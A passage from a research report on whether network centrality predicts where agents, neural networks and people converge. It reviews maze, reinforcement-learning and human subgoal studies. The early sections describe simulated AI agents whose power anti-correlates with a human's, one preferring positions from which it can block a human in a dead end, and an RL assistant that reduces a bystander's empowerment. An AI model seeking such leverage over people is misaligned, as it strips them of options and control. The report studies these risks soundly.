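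One of the worlds was a 7 × 7 maze with 31 open cells. At γ = 0.01, every junction had about the same high POWER, every corridor cell had less, and every dead end had the least. The formula for very short-sighted agents explains this. An agent that can stay put has two options at a dead end, three in a corridor and four at a junction of three corridors, so POWER should be close to 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 respectively. A junction's position in the maze makes almost no difference at this γ.

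At γ = 0.99, POWER was highest in a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris compares two junctions with the same number of exits. The agent needs at least ten steps to reach the bottom right corner from the first, but can reach any cell within seven steps from the second. A far-sighted agent has more POWER at the second junction. Harris found the same change on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

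This fits the predicted change from degree to closeness, but Harris identified the central cells from maps and did not calculate any centrality scores. The middle of a maze often has high betweenness too, so the maps are weak evidence for closeness in particular.

He describes the change as POWER concentrating into fewer states, which is true of the ranking but could mislead readers about how much POWER differs between states. The central junction is at most seven steps from any other cell, so by the bound for reversible moves, its POWER exceeds that of the worst dead end by at most 0.07 at γ = 0.99. For the short-sighted agent, the difference between a junction and a dead end is about 0.13.

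In reply to a comment, Harris suggested that agents would first move to high-POWER states, which he called "way stations", and then give up POWER as they pursued their different goals. He proposed testing this by plotting an agent's POWER along its route. The maps alone don't test his suggestion, because optimal agents may bypass the state with the most POWER, as in the example of college and trade school.

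### Two agents in one maze

If far-sighted agents all value the same few cells, they might compete for them. Harris thought he saw hints of this in his first results, and he then studied pairs of agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. In this two-agent setup, a state consists of both agents' positions.

The human first learns an optimal policy for each of many reward functions while the AI moves at random. The experimenters then freeze the human's policies and let the AI learn its best response to each one. The AI's POWER is its average value from these best responses. The human's POWER is the average value of its frozen policies, which are no longer optimal because the AI has stopped moving at random. The setup represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior is effectively fixed while it learns.

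The main result is the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all states, which was exactly 1 when they had the same reward function. When their reward functions were independent, it was about −0.5 on a 3 × 3 grid, so states that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. The POWER correlation reached zero only when the correlation between their rewards rose to roughly 0.2.

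In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, Harris and Simon Suo (2022) repeated the experiment in the 31-cell maze with independent rewards. They first allowed the agents to occupy the same cell, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 states, and then prohibited it, which leaves 930.

| Discount factor | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
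| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlations in the middle column are negative even though these agents can't get in each other's way. This is because each agent is assumed to have a separate random reward for every pair of positions, so whenever the AI moves, the human's rewards for being in each cell change completely. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, its POWER would too, and the correlation across all 961 pairs would be exactly zero. Harris and Suo call their finding "instrumental misalignment-by-default", but in this version it depends on each agent's reward varying with the other's position.

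In the same column, the correlation is closer to zero at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.1, which is also evidence against the idea that far-sighted agents compete more because they value fewer cells. Two agents can both prefer the middle of the maze without conflict if there is room for both.

The effect of barring the agents from sharing a cell depends on how far ahead they look. Under this rule, short-sighted agents both lose options by standing next to each other. In one example, the human's POWER without the rule was 0.680 with the AI beside it in a corridor and 0.653 with the AI at a junction. With the rule, these values were 0.640 and 0.651, so the order reversed. Because both agents benefit from keeping their distance, the correlation becomes less negative.

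For far-sighted agents the rule has the opposite effect. The AI's POWER is highest when the human is in a dead-end corridor and the AI is two steps away from being able to block the exit. Harris explained in his earlier reply that the AI prefers having the option to block the corridor to actually blocking it, since standing in the entrance would restrict its own movements. Harris and Suo observed informally that this pattern appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9.

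Blocking resembles Freeman's reading of betweenness as potential for control. But the value of standing near the corridor depends on whether the human is inside. Centrality computed on a map of the maze gives each cell one number, so it can't represent this dependence. An analyst would have to include the other agent's position in the state and predict how that agent will move.

Harris and Suo describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples. They note that real rewards are sparser than theirs and often follow power laws, with a few very large values. Early tests also suggested that the AI's initial policy, which the human learns against, affects the results fairly strongly. The AI knows the human's policy perfectly, while the human never adapts. The experiments show that such conflicts can arise between an ideal planner and a fixed opponent, but not how often trained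 systems would discover them or how often real goals would produce them.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, removed some of these idealisations by training an AI assistant with reinforcement learning. The assistant helps a simulated user in a 5 × 5 grid that also contains a bystander and movable boxes, and it has no goal concerning the bystander. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities, and compared the bystander's three-step empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. They measured empowerment as the influence of the bystander's actions under its actual policy, which can be less than the maximum used in the usual definition.

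Assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of layouts when trained to infer and serve the user's goal, but in 27% when trained to maximise the user's empowerment. For assistants that had to stand next to a box to move it, the rates were between 43% and 61%, and the objective made no significant difference. The layout alone is therefore a poor predictor of what a capable assistant will do to others, even when we know whom it is trying to help.

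Some assistants did use narrow passages. In one layout, an assistant that could push and pull boxes moved them from the sides of the grid to form a narrow passage, then stood in it until the user began to move that way. This behavior varied considerably between training runs. A betweenness score calculated from the original layout would not have identified the passage, because the assistant had not yet built it.

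## Bottlenecks in reinforcement learning and in trained neural networks

Harris calculated his agents' optimal behaviour directly. An agent that learns by trial and error must discover where to go, which can take a very long time if only the goal gives a reward. Researchers in reinforcement learning therefore looked for intermediate states that would be useful for an agent to learn to reach, whatever its task. These states are close to what this report calls waypoints, although the researchers wanted to speed up learning rather than predict what agents would seek.

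### Doorways as subgoals

The standard example of a bottleneck state is the single gap in a wall that divides a grid of cells into two rooms. The agent starts in the left room, and the only reward is at a goal somewhere in the right room. Random moves will keep the agent in the left room for a long time, and it learns nothing about the task until it happens to reach the goal. A ready-made skill for walking to the gap would help wherever in the right room the goal was.

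In 2002 Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, in *Q-Cut*, found bottlenecks by cutting the state graph. Their agent records its moves and builds a graph from them. The link from state $i$ to state $j$ gets a capacity equal to the fraction of visits to $i$ after which the agent moved to $j$. The algorithm then picks a source and a target, such as a state in the starting area and the goal. It finds the links with the smallest total capacity whose removal would leave no route from one to the other. It accepts this cut only if the quality

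$$\frac{|N_s|\,|N_t|}{A(N_s,N_t)}$$

is above a threshold, where $|N_s|$ and $|N_t|$ are the numbers of states on the two sides and $A(N_s,N_t)$ is the number of links between them. A good cut therefore separates two large regions that have few links between them. The states at the far end of those links become subgoals, and the agent learns a skill for reaching each one.

If the agent has been moving at random in the kite, the minimum cut from D to J is the link from H to I, which has a capacity of 1/3. The cut leaves eight states on one side and two on the other, so its quality is 16, which is also the number of pairs of states whose shortest paths use the link. The subgoal is I for an agent entering the tail and H for one leaving it.

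Menache and colleagues compared Q-Cut with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, in two-room mazes. On average over 50 runs, Q-Cut was noticeably faster within two or three episodes and nearly optimal within 20 to 30. An earlier method, which looked for states that were common on successful trips and rare on unsuccessful ones, had needed about 25 episodes to produce a significant improvement. In a six-room maze, an extended version of Q-Cut typically found its first bottleneck halfway through the first episode, before the agent had found the goal.

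Turner and colleagues later cited this work as a case of agents navigating towards "convergently instrumental bottleneck states". That description fits an agent that starts in the left room and could have any goal in the right one. But the agent doesn't need the gap between the rooms to reach a goal in the left room. How convergent a bottleneck is therefore depends on how many combinations of start and goal it lies between, which is what betweenness counts.

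### Subgoals at peaks of betweenness

Şimşek and Barto, in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, argued that a doorway is a useful subgoal because it lies between many starts and many destinations. They scored each state by its betweenness, with a weight on each trip. An analyst can account for reward by giving more weight to trips that serve the agent's needs. If links have costs, the shortest path is the one with the lowest total cost. A state becomes a subgoal if its score is at least as high as every neighbour's. The kite has only one such state, H.

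They applied the definition to five tasks, including Taxi, Playroom, Rooms and Shortcut. In Taxi, the agent drives around a 5 × 5 grid, picks up a passenger and delivers them. In Playroom, the agent has an eye, a hand and a marker, and it can operate a light switch, a music button, a ball and a bell. A toy monkey makes frightened sounds if the bell rings while music is playing. Rooms is the two-room grid, and Shortcut is a grid with one extra action that jumps between two distant cells.

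| Task | Where betweenness peaks | Goals in the test | Control with random subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | The two cells beside the doorway | 100 random goals | Yes |
| Shortcut | The two ends of the jump | 100 random goals | Yes |
| Playroom | States from which the agent can change the light, the music or the monkey | 100 random goals | Yes |
| Taxi | Deliveries, pick-ups and two cells that restrict movement | Delivering passengers | Yes |
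| Tic-Tac-Toe | Boards from which the agent can set up a fork | Winning | No |

In Rooms, betweenness peaks in the cells next to the doorway. If each room has $n$ cells, the doorway lies between $n^2$ pairs of cells. A cell next to it separates $n-1$ cells from $n+1$, which gives $n^2-1$ pairs. That cell also lies on some paths within its own room, which raise its total slightly above the doorway's.

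For Tic-Tac-Toe, Şimşek and Barto gave a weight of 1 to paths that ended in a win for the agent and 0 to all others. The highest-scoring board gave the agent two ways to create a fork, a position with two threats that the opponent cannot both block. Nine other peaks also let the agent create a fork at once, and some trivial ones let it win immediately. Different weights would produce different peaks.

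The learning tests compared an agent that had only the basic actions with one that also had skills for reaching the betweenness peaks. A third agent had skills for reaching randomly chosen subgoals, with the same number of skills usable from the same number of states. In Rooms, Shortcut and Playroom, the goal of each of the 100 tasks was a state picked at random, which is close to the assumption behind ordinary betweenness. The betweenness skills greatly reduced the total steps the agent needed. The skills for random subgoals helped in some cases, but much less. The betweenness skills also improved learning in Taxi.

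The Tic-Tac-Toe result is weaker evidence. Şimşek and Barto gave the agent a single skill for reaching any of the ten fork boards and set its initial value high enough that the agent would try it often. They ran no control experiment because it was unclear what to compare such a skill with.

These results show that states with high betweenness are better subgoals than random states for agents with varied goals. They don't show that betweenness is better than closeness or degree, since no agent had skills for reaching the states where those measures peak.

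An earlier report, *Betweenness Centrality as a Basis for Forming Skills* (2007), used source-specific betweenness instead. Şimşek and Barto reasoned that an agent forming a skill should look at the graph from where it is, unlike an analyst who studies the whole network. In a grid with four rooms, the method identified the eight cells beside the doorways, but it also produced skills that led the agent out of the corners towards the middle of a room. Random skills also did well there, though not as well as the chosen ones, so some of the benefit comes from having any skill that moves the agent a long way at once.

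### What graph cuts and closeness miss

Şimşek and Barto list Shortcut and Tic-Tac-Toe as tasks where graph cutting fails. Graph cutting finds regions with few links between them, and a shortcut creates no such regions. Suppose an open room has 10 × 10 cells. Cutting it in half removes 10 links, for a quality of 50 × 50/10 = 250. Adding a shortcut between the halves raises the number of removed links to 11 and lowers the quality to about 227, so the score gives the algorithm no basis for selecting the shortcut's ends. Betweenness identifies them because many shortest paths use the shortcut.

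Betweenness is high for both the shortcut and the only doorway, so the score alone does not distinguish them. The difference matters for predicting convergence because blocking the shortcut would only lengthen some trips, whereas blocking the doorway would make half the goals unreachable.

Movement penalties can also create waypoints that a cut would miss. In another grid, the penalty was 0.1 for each move from a dark cell and 0.001 for each move from a light cell. Every cell was linked to its neighbours, but the low-penalty routes ran through two places that worked like doorways. Şimşek and Barto let an agent wander for 40,000 steps, built a separate graph from each 1,000 moves and counted how often each state was a peak. The counts identified both places, although the agent never had a map of the whole grid. Two of their earlier methods, based on local cuts and short-term novelty, found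 fewer than one subgoal in 20 trials.

Some papers use closeness to find bottlenecks. In *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) score each state by the inverse of its summed distance to all others, using distances learned by a neural network. They use these scores to select a fifth of the states, which they call bottlenecks because, they argue, many paths pass through states with high centrality. But states with high closeness need not have many paths through them. In the kite, the top fifth by ordinary closeness is F and G, which leaves out H and I, the only two states whose removal would split the graph.

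The mistake is easy to miss in a symmetrical maze, because a doorway between two similar rooms is also near the middle. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) reports that the centre of an open grid has the highest empowerment, and that when walls divide an 8 × 8 grid, the gaps in them score high. According to the paper, this is because the agent's choice of skill at a gap strongly affects how soon it reaches other states. Such a gap may be both a waypoint and a good holding position. If one room were much larger than the other, the gap would still be a waypoint, but the best place to wait would probably be somewhere inside the larger room.

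### Clusters instead of subgoals

Evans and Şimşek (2023), in *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning*, compared betweenness skills with skills for moving between clusters of states. They found the clusters with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for a division of the graph that maximises

$$\sum_i\left(e_i-\rho\,a_i^2\right)$$

where $e_i$ is the share of links that lie inside cluster $i$, $a_i$ is the share with at least one end in it, and ρ controls how readily clusters merge. The algorithm starts with small clusters and merges them into larger ones, so an agent can have skills for crossing part of a room, leaving the room and crossing a building, each built from the skills below it.

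Louvain skills led to clearly faster learning than betweenness skills in five of the six environments tested, with 40 runs in each. The exception was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between poles, where no set of skills helped much. Louvain skills also did best in a two-floor office with 2,537 states, the largest environment in which learning was measured.

The comparison between Louvain and betweenness skills mainly suggests that an agent needs more than a list of waypoints to learn quickly. It doesn't show that betweenness picked the wrong states, since the two sets of skills overlapped considerably, and in Towers of Hanoi every Louvain skill passed through a betweenness peak. But the Louvain agents also had skills for moving around within a room, and their skills formed several levels. When Evans and Şimşek kept the same Louvain skills but removed the levels, agents learned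 more slowly. The betweenness skills had only one level, and the agent could start each of them only from the 30 states nearest its subgoal, a small part of a large office.

### Bottlenecks that agents fail to find

A learning agent may never reach a state that lies on every route to its goal. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) studied bottlenecks that bring no reward of their own. They used a grid in which four agents must get past three lasers to reach an exit. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour to let the others pass, but it dies if it enters a beam of another colour. The agents are rewarded for reaching the exit but not for crossing a beam.

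Molinghen and Lenaerts trained five algorithms, with 16 runs each. Two of them, MASER and HAVEN, were designed to exploit subgoals, but neither did better than VDN, a simpler algorithm that had already failed at this task. When agents were rewarded for crossing lasers, MASER and HAVEN solved it. On a map with two lasers, Molinghen and Lenaerts added a crossing reward that left the optimal policy unchanged, then delayed it by up to four steps. The sooner the reward came, the better the agents learned.

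The state graph and the optimal policy were the same for every delay, so no centrality score could have predicted these differences. Betweenness can indicate where successful agents will go, but not whether a given training process will produce one.

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, reports that bottlenecks help agents explore, work out which earlier decisions led to a reward, and transfer skills between tasks, since bottlenecks depend mostly on how the environment works rather than on the current goal. But most bottleneck methods need an explicit graph of discrete states and struggle in large or continuous environments. With a few exceptions, researchers also don't understand well how aiming for bottlenecks contributes to earning more reward. The evidence for betweenness as a guide to useful waypoints is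 therefore strongest in small environments that can be mapped completely.

### Networks trained on shortest paths

In the experiments so far, researchers calculated the central states and built skills around them. In *Learning to Decompose*, Li and McClelland (2025) asked whether neural networks would come to favour such states without anyone identifying them. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to list the nodes on a shortest path from a start to a goal. One dataset had 30 graphs of 8 nodes each, and the other had 50 random graphs of 15 nodes each. Each graph appeared in ten versions with different node labels.

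Li and McClelland trained the networks on three quarters of the start–goal pairs and tested them on the remaining pairs whose routes had at least two nodes between start and goal. A network that wrote out the route one node at a time got the entire route right for 80% of these pairs. A masked network, which filled in blanks in any order, got 98% right, but it had the advantage of being given the number of blanks.

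Any network that has learned shortest paths will often pass through nodes with high betweenness, because betweenness measures how often shortest paths pass through a node. The informative cases are therefore pairs of nodes with several equally short routes between them. The training procedure chose among these routes at random, so it did not directly favor any of them. Both kinds of network still picked the route with the highest average betweenness more often than chance, without being given the betweenness scores. People choosing subgoals in the same 8-node graphs show a similar preference.

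Average betweenness also predicted the networks' choices better than average degree. Li and McClelland describe the effects as small, partly because routes that are high on one measure are often high on the other. There was still strong evidence that the preference exists. The Bayes factors, which measure how much better one explanation accounts for the data than another, were above 1,717 in favour of betweenness in all four training runs.

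Li and McClelland tested whether the networks preferred central nodes only because those nodes appeared more often in training. They added filler paths, mostly single links, until all the nodes appeared about equally often. The preference remained in the network that writes routes one node at a time, the only kind for which this test made sense. They suggest that a network learns little from single links, since the start and goal are already in the question. The preference may instead depend on how often a node appears in the solutions to problems that require some work.

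The preference depended on learning efficient routes, not just the graph's links. Networks trained on random walks learned to produce valid walks, some of which happened to be shortest paths, but they did not favour routes with high betweenness. Networks trained on Hamiltonian paths, which visit every node exactly once, also showed no bias towards central nodes in their errors. The preference also appeared in LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input in sequence, and in transformers that received a list of links for a graph they had never seen. The better of these transformers solved over 60% of the longer problems on unseen graphs.

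The results on subgoals were less clear. If we treat the first blank that a masked network fills in as its subgoal, the networks' choices did not resemble people's. The networks tended to fill in nodes with low betweenness first or last, and central nodes in between. Before filling in any blanks, however, they assigned a higher probability to central nodes appearing somewhere on the route. They had apparently learned which nodes were likely to matter without planning through them first.

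### Why the preference declines

The preference for central routes rose sharply early in training, then fell gradually and settled at a lower level that was still above chance. Li and McClelland's explanation is that central nodes appear in the solutions to many problems, so a network can pick up a general bias towards them before it has mastered individual routes. The network solves problems that involve the most central node earlier than others, but it also inserts central nodes into routes where they don't belong. The bias matters less as the network learns the exceptions.

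In the kite graph, there are three equally short routes from A to G, through B, D and F. Of these three nodes, F has the highest betweenness, so a half-trained network biased towards high-betweenness nodes would go through F more than a third of the time. A perfectly trained network would have no need to favour F. But every successful trip from A to J has to go through H, however well trained the network is.

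This suggests that as agents become more capable, they will rely less on central states that have equally good alternatives, but no less on those that have no alternative. Someone extrapolating from a partly trained system's visits might therefore overestimate how strongly a better system would converge on F, but would not have this problem with H. If betweenness predicts the behaviour of very capable agents, it will probably work best for states that are hard to avoid.

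The evidence for this is limited because the networks had only one or two layers, they copied correct routes instead of pursuing rewards, and the preference never disappeared. The half-trained networks erred towards nodes with high betweenness, presumably because they had learned from efficient routes, whereas the random walkers described earlier gather at nodes with high degree. So two agents that navigate equally badly may gather in different states, depending on how they learned.

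### Passing through and keeping hold

A useful subgoal is not necessarily an asset that an agent will try to keep. Şimşek and Barto's skills end when the agent reaches the subgoal, and the agent then chooses what to do next. In Q-Cut, the agent learns to reach a bottleneck because the algorithm gives it an artificial reward for arriving. After 25 episodes, the Q-Cut agents visited the bottlenecks more than any other states, but this partly reflects how Menache and colleagues designed the agents. Li and McClelland's networks only list nodes, so they cannot stay at a node or lose access to it.

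The agents in the room experiments also had no reason to hold the doorway, because it was always open and they could return to it at any time. The bound on POWER for reversible moves implies that a far-sighted agent in such a world gains almost nothing by standing in the doorway instead of a few steps away.

The survey by Klissarov and colleagues also gives a key that opens a door as an example of a bottleneck. This case is different if the agent can lose the key, because an agent that expects to need the door again would then have a reason to keep the key, and more reason if someone else might take it. The laser task comes closest to this, since an agent sometimes has to stay in a beam while the others cross, but it does so to help its team and nobody tries to move it. To test whether agents protect bottlenecks, an experiment would have to let the doorway close, or let another agent close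 it, and measure how much reward the first agent gave up to keep it open.

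## Experiments with people: subgoals and bargaining positions

Researchers can ask people which intermediate places they would aim for, as well as watch where they go. Most of these experiments used small networks, so the researchers could compute several centrality measures and compare them with people's choices. Betweenness best predicted the subgoals people chose for ordinary trips, while eigenvector centrality was the best predictor in a puzzle that forbade going back. Neither predicted who did well when people bargained with their neighbours.

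### Where people would put a bus stop

Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, taught forty people the layout of an imaginary town with ten locations. The participants never saw a map. They spent 40 to 55 minutes learning which three locations were next to each location, and had to infer the overall shape from that. The researchers then told them that they would make deliveries between random locations, and that they could first choose a site for a bus stop, which they could reach from anywhere in one step.

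The town had two groups of five locations, joined by a single link. After adjusting for chance, participants picked the two locations at the ends of that link as their first choice 4.4 times as often as the other locations. This was sensible because they would earn a bonus point for every delivery that the bus stop shortened. A stop at either end of the link would shorten 32 of the 90 possible deliveries, while a stop anywhere else would shorten at most 20.

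| Location | Links | Summed distance | Betweenness (out of 36 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At an end of the joining link | 3 | 17 | 20.33 |
| One step from the nearer end | 3 | 21 | 6 |
| Two steps from the nearer end | 3 | 26 | 0.33 |

All ten locations have three neighbours, so they tie on degree and eigenvector centrality. Neither measure can explain the preference, but betweenness and closeness can. The question also combines two kinds of convergence. The bus stop is like a holding position because participants did not yet know their deliveries, but it is also like a waypoint because they would use it in the middle of a trip.

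Mentioning a bus stop might have prompted people to look for a central place, so Solway and colleagues ran further experiments without one. In a town of 19 locations with one bottleneck, ten people named places on the shortest route between a start and a goal, and they tended to name the bottleneck first. Another 21 people judged whether a route would pass through a given location. They responded faster when the location was the bottleneck, even when the correct answer was no. The faster "no" answers suggest that people use the bottleneck to organise their knowledge of the town and don't just like to travel through it.

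### Thirty graphs and three kinds of question

Most theories of how people choose subgoals make the same prediction for a graph with one obvious bottleneck. To distinguish between the theories, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, drew 30 graphs at random from 1,676 eight-node graphs that suited their experiment. Each participant learned one graph. After excluding 146 people who navigated too inefficiently, the researchers analysed data from the remaining 806. The locations appeared in random order around a circle, so distance on the screen did not indicate distance in the graph. While navigating, people saw only the links from their current location.

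After 60 practice trips, participants chose a location they would visit along the way for each of ten trips. For each of the same trips, they then chose a location they would set as a subgoal, or clicked on the goal if they would set none. Finally, they chose one location to use for instant teleportation if they did the task again.

Correa and colleagues propose that people choose subgoals that make planning cheaper. In their account, heading from location $s$ to subgoal $z$ is worth

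$$R(s,z)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{steps in the route}+\text{time spent planning it}\big]$$

where planning time is the number of operations a search method needs. The value of a complete plan is the sum over its stages, and the value of a subgoal is the average over all the trips that a person might have to make, with the person free to ignore the subgoal when it doesn't help.

If there are three options at every step and the goal is six steps away, a person has 3⁶ = 729 six-step routes to consider. If the person first plans to a familiar place halfway and then plans the rest, there are only 27 + 27 = 54. Planning this way is worthwhile only if the detour is small. Good subgoals therefore tend to lie on or near short routes between many pairs of places, which is roughly what betweenness measures.

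The best subgoals also depend on how a person searches. One method, iterative deepening, examines all routes of one step, then all routes of up to two steps, and so on until it finds the goal. Across all 11,117 connected graphs with eight nodes, the best subgoals for this method correlate strongly with betweenness. Someone who searches by wandering at random can't save time with a subgoal, since the walk might have reached the goal without passing through it. For that method, the subgoals that add the least time correlate strongly with degree, which also predicts where random walkers gather.

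The table shows how much better each theory predicted people's answers than random choice did. The figures are likelihood-ratio statistics and are comparable within a column.

| Basis for choosing subgoals | Visit along the way | Set as a subgoal | Teleport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 4,666 | 5,598 | 307 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 3,941 | 5,183 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 3,403 | 4,413 | 55 |
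| Compact description of routes | 3,073 | 3,930 | 114 |
| Inferred clusters | 3,056 | 3,679 | 102 |
| Number of past visits | 2,673 | 3,223 | 103 |
| Degree | 1,923 | 2,534 | 116 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 1,822 | 687 | 40 |
| Graph cut | 1,236 | 1,504 | 1 |

Breadth-first search examines locations in order of their distance from the start. Solway and colleagues proposed the "compact description" theory, according to which people divide a graph into regions so that they can describe all its shortest routes as briefly as possible by reusing parts of them. According to the "inferred clusters" theory, people expect the world to consist of densely linked clusters and work out which locations belong together.

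Betweenness best predicted the answers to all three questions. It even outperformed the planning-effort account meant to explain it, perhaps because people use something like betweenness as a shortcut for finding subgoals that keep planning effort low. Graph cutting did poorly, probably because many of the 30 graphs do not divide neatly into two regions. For the two questions about particular trips, its average coefficient was slightly negative, so people tended to choose locations it ranked lower.

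Correa and colleagues did not test closeness or eigenvector centrality. In one of their graphs, the locations with the highest betweenness were also within two steps of every other location, so closeness might have predicted the answers nearly as well. The experiment is good evidence that betweenness predicts people's answers better than degree or graph cuts do, but not that it predicts them better than closeness does.

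People might also have named the places they had visited most. To rule this out, the experimenters made half of the practice trips single steps, which they chose to even out the visits. Betweenness predicted the answers better than the number of past visits did. How people estimate betweenness remains unclear, since calculating it exactly requires finding the shortest paths between all pairs of locations.

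The answers were only weakly related to behaviour. When several routes were equally short, people took one through the subgoal they later named in 75.4% of cases, compared with 70.5% expected by chance. Betweenness was the best predictor of which of these routes people took, as it was for the neural networks that learned shortest paths. People who named subgoals more often also took somewhat shorter routes. But the instructions had suggested that setting subgoals might help, so the experiment can't show how often people would have planned this way unprompted.

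### The effect of practice

People's choices also depend on the trips they have made. In an experiment from *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (Tomov, Yagati and colleagues, 2020), 87 people navigated a symmetric network of ten subway stations that had no clusters. They practised going from station 1 to 3, from 4 to 6 and from 10 to 7, along with random trips. They then had to go from station 6 to 1 by one of two equally long routes, one starting through station 5 and the other through station 7.

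No centrality score computed from the links favours either route, but 58 people set off through station 5. Tomov and colleagues had predicted this because they assumed that people group stations that occur in the same trip. With that grouping, the route through 5 crosses between groups once and the route through 7 crosses twice.

In a second experiment, removing a station made the route through 5 longer than the alternative. After similar practice, 53 of 78 people still set off on the route through 5, significantly more than in a control group that had practised only random trips.

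Giving the practised trips more weight in the betweenness calculation would not account for this in the original network, because the three trips add the same total weight to the stations on each route. People seem to have learned which stations belong together, and this affected their choices separately from how many trips ran through each station. Someone predicting their movements would therefore need to know which trips they had practised, as well as the map.

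### Puzzles that forbid going back

A different centrality measure ranked first when people could not reuse a node. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, gave people 90 puzzles on their phones. Each puzzle was a grid with four to eight gems and about a quarter of its links missing. Players had 60 seconds to draw a path from the start through every gem without passing through the same node twice. They could undo moves, but this used up time. The analysis covers the 65 of 160 recruits who tried at least 80 puzzles.

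Eluchans and colleagues compared seven ways of predicting which nodes players would use on the way to the gems: degree, closeness, betweenness, eigenvector centrality, relevant goal information, how often a node lay on a shortest solution, and a baseline that treated all nodes on possible solutions alike. They converted each set of scores into probabilities of visiting the nodes and measured how likely these made the players' actual choices. Eigenvector centrality fitted the choices best, and the shortest-solution measure fitted them worst, even worse than the baseline.

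The rule against revisiting nodes may explain why. A state in this puzzle includes the path so far as well as the current node, so the state graph differs from the grid on the screen. Each move rules out a node for later use, and a short route to the next gem may block the only route to a later one.

The same thing can happen in the kite. Suppose a player at F has to collect gems at B and I, both two steps away. Going to I first fails, because the only way back is through H. The player can reach B in two steps through A, D or G. Of these, G has the highest betweenness, but going through it also fails, because the player would then have used both F and G, the only ways from the body of the kite to H. Going through D, which has the highest eigenvector centrality in the kite, succeeds, because the player can continue from B to G, H and I.

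A state that many routes depend on can therefore be bad to visit early if the agent can use it only once. Well-connected surroundings are safer because they usually offer another way forward after the agent has used up some nodes. Eluchans and colleagues suggest that players were avoiding dead ends and keeping future options open, which they relate to empowerment.

This explanation does not match the measure, because the puzzle forbids most of the walks that eigenvector centrality counts. Eigenvector centrality can therefore be at most a rough guide to how many unused routes remain. A better measure would count only paths that avoid the nodes already on the player's route, so its scores would change after every move.

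The comparison may also put betweenness at a disadvantage. Eluchans and colleagues left out nodes that were part of every solution, because players had no choice about visiting them. This makes sense for studying preferences, but it removes the unavoidable waypoints, where betweenness should predict best. Some visits to well-connected nodes might have been mistakes, since random movement tends to lead to nodes with many links. A planning model that sometimes moved at random fitted the players better than one that didn't, and it needed more randomness for puzzles that required planning further ahead. Giving people the same grids with and without the rule against revisiting would help show whether the rule causes the preference.

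### The weak middle of a line

When people bargain, a central position can still be weak. In 1983 Karen Cook and colleagues reported experiments on exchange networks, in which linked people could divide a fixed number of points if they agreed on the split. One network was based on a line of five people. Each pair of neighbours on the line could divide 24 points, while some other links were worth only 8. Each person could complete only one exchange per round.

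The table numbers the positions along the line and uses only the 24-point links.

| Position | Links | Summed distance | Betweenness (out of 6 pairs) | Eigenvector score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (middle) | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.58 |
| 2, 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 1, 5 (ends) | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.29 |

The middle position ranks first on closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality, and ties for first on degree, but the people in positions 2 and 4 did best. According to figures reproduced in *Power and Centrality* (Bonacich, 1987), they kept an average of 13.97 of the 24 points when they traded with the middle, which left the middle about 10, and 15.43 when they traded with an end, which left the end about 8.6.

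With one exchange each, five people can complete at most two 24-point exchanges in a round, and someone is left over. There are three ways to do this:

- 1 trades with 2, and 3 trades with 4, which leaves out 5.
- 1 trades with 2, and 4 trades with 5, which leaves out 3.
- 2 trades with 3, and 4 trades with 5, which leaves out 1.

Positions 2 and 4 trade in all three cases. The other three people compete for these two partners, so any of them can be left without a trade. The person in the middle has two possible partners, but both can trade with someone else instead. The people at the ends have only one possible partner each.

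Bonacich (2011), in *Exchange Networks*, simulates how this competition moves prices. Simulated people who fail to trade in one round offer more in the next, and those who succeed offer less. In the line, positions 1, 3 and 5 have to keep raising their offers, while 2 and 4 can lower theirs. In an earlier simulation by Cook and colleagues, positions 2 and 4 got about 17 points from the middle and 18 from the ends, so the real participants exploited their advantage less than the simulated ones did.

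The advantage of positions 2 and 4 might be smaller outside explicit bargaining. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* compared binding deals with reciprocal exchange in a laboratory experiment. The researchers expected people with more alternative partners to use their power less in reciprocal exchange, and the results partly supported their predictions.

Betweenness fails here because nothing travels through position 3, in the middle, so it has no messages to withhold. When positions 2 and 3 trade, the round is over for both. Bonacich, following Cook and colleagues, calls relations positive when exchange in one depends on exchange in another, as when people pass on information, and negative when exchange in one rules out exchange in another.

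### Power from weak neighbours

Bonacich proposed a single formula for both kinds of network. Each person's score depends on the scores of their neighbours:

$$c_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,(\alpha+\beta c_j)$$

Here α only sets the scale. The parameter β determines how the neighbours' scores count. When it is positive, having powerful neighbours raises a person's score, and when it is negative, it lowers it. As long as β is between −1/λ and 1/λ, the formula is equivalent to

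$$c_i=\alpha\left[W_1(i)+\beta W_2(i)+\beta^2W_3(i)+\beta^3W_4(i)+\dots\right]$$

where $W_n(i)$ is again the number of walks of length $n$ that start at $i$. For positive β this gives the same ranking as Katz centrality, and at β = 0 it gives degree. A negative β subtracts walks of even length and adds walks of odd length. A neighbour's other partners therefore count against a person, and the other partners of those partners count in the person's favour.

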